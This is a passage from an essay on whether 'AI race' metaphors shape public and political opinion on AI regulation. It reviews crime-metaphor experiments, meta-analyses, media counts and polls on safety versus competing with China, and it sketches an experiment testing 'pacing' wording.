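Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Both accounts can be right, since a company may want a speed limit but not the one a competitor proposed.

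## Evidence that racing language changes opinions

Zvi Mowshowitz believed that "Pacing the Frontier" attracted signatories who would have refused to endorse a "pause". If he was right, some people's support for a proposal depended on a single word. Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor gives a reason to expect this, but experimental results are mixed, and the effects are usually small.

### A beast or a virus

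The best-known experiment is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read a version that began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison", and the other half read one that began "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison". One later phrase also differed, but the crime figures were the same. The students then wrote what the city should do.

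74% of those who read about a beast mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties. Only 56% of those who read about a virus did so, and the rest preferred to look for causes or improve schools and the economy. The gap was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans. Most of the students said the statistics were the part of the text that had influenced them most, and only 3% chose the metaphor.

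Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four experiments online. Changing one word, from "beast" to "virus", produced a similar gap of 71% to 54% among 253 Americans. The gap disappeared when participants instead thought of a synonym for one of the words and then read a text without the metaphor. In another experiment, participants chose an issue to investigate. About 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. But the metaphor had no effect on this choice when it came in the last sentence of the text. They concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If so, a senator who talks about the AI race at the start of a hearing should influence listeners more than one who mentions it at the end.

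None of these experiments included a text with a neutral word in place of the metaphor. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added one that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without words such as "ravaging", which could have reinforced either metaphor. Participants ranked five policies instead of proposing their own, and in two of the four experiments they ranked them both before and after reading.

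Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, 53% of those who read about crime described as a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for the virus and 56% for the neutral version. Reading about crime did make people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Similarly, news of Chinese progress in AI might make readers want to go faster whether or not the journalist calls it a race.

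*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the 2013 paper that Steen and colleagues were following up, had found an effect even among people who could not remember the metaphor. The dispute continued when *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) found the effect again, although public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. A German-language replication of Thibodeau and Boroditsky's first study succeeded in 2016, and a reanalysis of Steen and colleagues' own data also found framing effects.

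### Small effects on average

One meta-analysis combined the results of 91 experiments on political topics from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical text with a neutral one, which excluded the 2011 crime study. On average, the metaphors shifted people's answers by 0.11 standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. A shift of that size would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 54%.

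Some of these experiments changed only a few words, such as by calling a political dispute a "battle". Their average effect was 0.04, which would raise support from 50% to less than 52%. Others built the whole text around a comparison, and their average effect was 0.22, enough to raise support from 50% to about 59%. For example, election coverage that focuses on who is ahead in the polls treats the election as a race even if it never uses the word. An article about how many months China is behind may therefore influence readers more than the phrase "AI race" does.

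Metaphors also had a larger average effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes such as policy preferences (0.10). Talk of a race might persuade people that America and China are racing without persuading them to give up safety rules. These averages may be too high, because experiments published in journals found larger effects than those in dissertations and other less selective outlets.

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, an older meta-analysis, likewise found only a weak correlation of 0.07 between the use of metaphor and attitude change. But the correlation rose to 0.42 when a message about a familiar subject used a single, novel metaphor near the beginning. Few voters have heard AI policy compared to a safety car, so that comparison might affect them more than the old expression "arms race", though people who don't watch motor racing would need it explained first.

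In an experiment described in The Conversation, psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock asked 3,000 Americans to read a short article about either a "war against" or a "race against" climate change. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk, and were more willing to change their behaviour. Readers of a neutral version tended to fall between the two groups, so "race" may have made the problem seem less pressing than neutral wording did. Unlike the AI race, though, the race against climate change has no rival country and puts everyone on the same side.

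"Arms race" also suggests a military threat, so people may react to it more as they do to "war". Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* reports that war metaphors about climate change increased fear and anxiety, especially among Republicans. Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes, however, so a metaphor can frighten people without persuading them.

### How common race language is

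Racing language can only influence people who come across it. In *Contending Frames*, a study for the Washington research organisation CSET, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted how often these described it in any of four ways.

| Description of AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
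|---|---|---|
| A competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| A replacement for human workers | 688 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them. Many were ordinary business reports. The share that described AI as a competition peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled off.

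These counts are rough. The search looked for words such as "arms race", "battle" or "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it missed articles that discussed a race at length in other terms. It also included commercial rivalry, and competition articles mentioned Google more often than any other organisation.

About 30% of the occurrences came from the press release distributors PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, so much of the language of competition came directly from companies and other organisations. The study ends before ChatGPT and the American chip controls, so race language may have become much more common since.

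### Testing messages about an arms race

The largest relevant experiment on AI itself is from 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the answers of 2,000 Americans, all of whom first read that "Leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". About a quarter read nothing more. The others also read a short news article containing one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
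- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

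The message quoting Musk reduced agreement with the first statement by 27%, but no message had any other clear effect. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably increase support for military investment, and neither warning noticeably increased support for cooperation. GovAI also found almost no correlation between the answers to the two statements (−0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

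The result for Musk's message is hard to interpret, because the message quoting Hawking contained a similar warning and did not have the same effect. People may have responded to Musk himself or to the wording, or the result may have been due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant even if no message works.

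The experiment also can't show whether the words "arms race" change opinions, because every respondent read them. It tested arguments about an arms race on people who had just been told that one was beginning.

More recent experiments have looked at other questions. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study in which a scenario about an AI-driven national conflict raised the estimated chance of a joint American and Chinese pause from 13% to 19%. The study had only 42 participants, who were asked how likely a pause was, not whether they wanted one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that compared ways of regulating AI, not ways of describing the competition. The same survey also asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which suggests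 that the public in both supposed racing countries wants rules.

### Polls on winning and slowing down

Pollsters get different impressions of what Americans want depending on whether their questions mention a downside. For *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China led instead. It concluded that the public gave "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win.

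Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* instead gave voters a choice between "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased the risks. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a later Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters that made China part of the choice.

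| Poll | What the question asked people to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important American leadership is | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave 10 |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How concerning Chinese leadership would be | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10, and 38% gave 10 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules that slow innovation, or fewer rules that increase risk | 62% chose strict rules and 20% fewer rules |
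| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |

The polls are compatible, since someone can think American leadership is very important and safety is even more important. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, Swartz found that majorities supported keeping the American lead, slowing China's development, and setting stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive. A politician could truthfully cite this survey to support either winning the race or regulating AI.

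The wording of Change Research's question probably increased support for the safety side. Hardly anyone opposes making AI "safe and fair", and slower innovation is a mild drawback compared with, say, losing a war. But a majority still supported stricter rules when the question included losing the lead to China, and even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. Losing a lead is vague, though, and voters might answer differently if a pollster told them how far ahead China would get or what it could do with its advantage.

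Two polls from less neutral sources had similar results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on one commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants stronger copyright protection. TIME reported in 2024 on an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans, in which 63% of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The pollster said people overwhelmingly preferred a "third path" of AI development with guardrails to either extreme. A middle option that seems to avoid both dangers is bound to be popular, whether or not a government could deliver it.

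None of these questions was about whether governments should deliberately slow the most capable AI. People who support rules that slow innovation as a side effect may not support a rule meant to slow it.

### From voters to officials

Officials may react differently from survey respondents because they hear arguments about China repeatedly, get advice from specialists and lobbyists, and have party positions to defend. Even so, support for regulating AI rose among local US officials between 2022 and 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), with Republicans less supportive than Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so events may have changed their minds without any new metaphor.

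Abiri argues that the fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against AI regulation in Washington, and quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China". But a politician who already opposed regulation would also have reason to use the phrase. Companies pointed to DeepSeek to justify several policies they had already wanted before most people had heard of DeepSeek, which suggests that in those cases they chose the language to suit their interests.

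The Biden administration's chip controls are harder to explain this way, because they reduced Nvidia's sales. Transformer traces the strategy partly to officials' beliefs about AGI, but these are predictions that someone could hold without using the word "race".

Politicians who accept the metaphor can also support different policies. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell both wanted America to win, yet he supported the ban on state AI laws and she helped to defeat it. Race language may limit the arguments politicians feel able to make more than it determines how they vote. None of the experiments tests this possibility or Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could start one.

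### An experiment on pacing

None of the experiments described here tested "pace car", "pacing" or "speed limit". A researcher could do so by giving people the same policy under different names. Suppose Congress was considering a law that made AI companies wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Each of five groups would read about the law under a different name: "waiting period", "speed limit", "pacing", "pause" or "safety car". The rest of the text would be identical and explain exactly what the law allowed. Half of each group would also read that America was in a race with China.

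Participants would then say whether they supported the law. They would also say whether they thought AI development would stop, who they thought would control its speed, and whether they thought Chinese companies would have to obey. The answers would show whether a word had increased support by making the policy clearer or by misleading people about it. If "pacing" was more popular than "pause" only because readers thought nothing would slow down, its advantage might disappear once the law took effect.

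Researchers would need to choose the wording carefully. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute asked experts and advocates whether possible metaphors and other descriptions of AI were apt and usable before testing them. An experiment on pacing should also include a group that hears both sides' metaphors, as people do in a real debate. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude from a review of the research that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

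The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two wordings, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group. They would need about 9,800 to detect a difference of 0.04, which is typical of experiments that change only a few words. They would need only a little over a hundred in each group if the effect were as large as the one in the first crime experiment.

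These numbers make it especially hard to test legislators. Congress has 535 voting members, so even if all of them took part, each of the five groups would have 107. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one the beast and virus metaphors produced, but not nearly enough to detect the small effects that most later studies have found.
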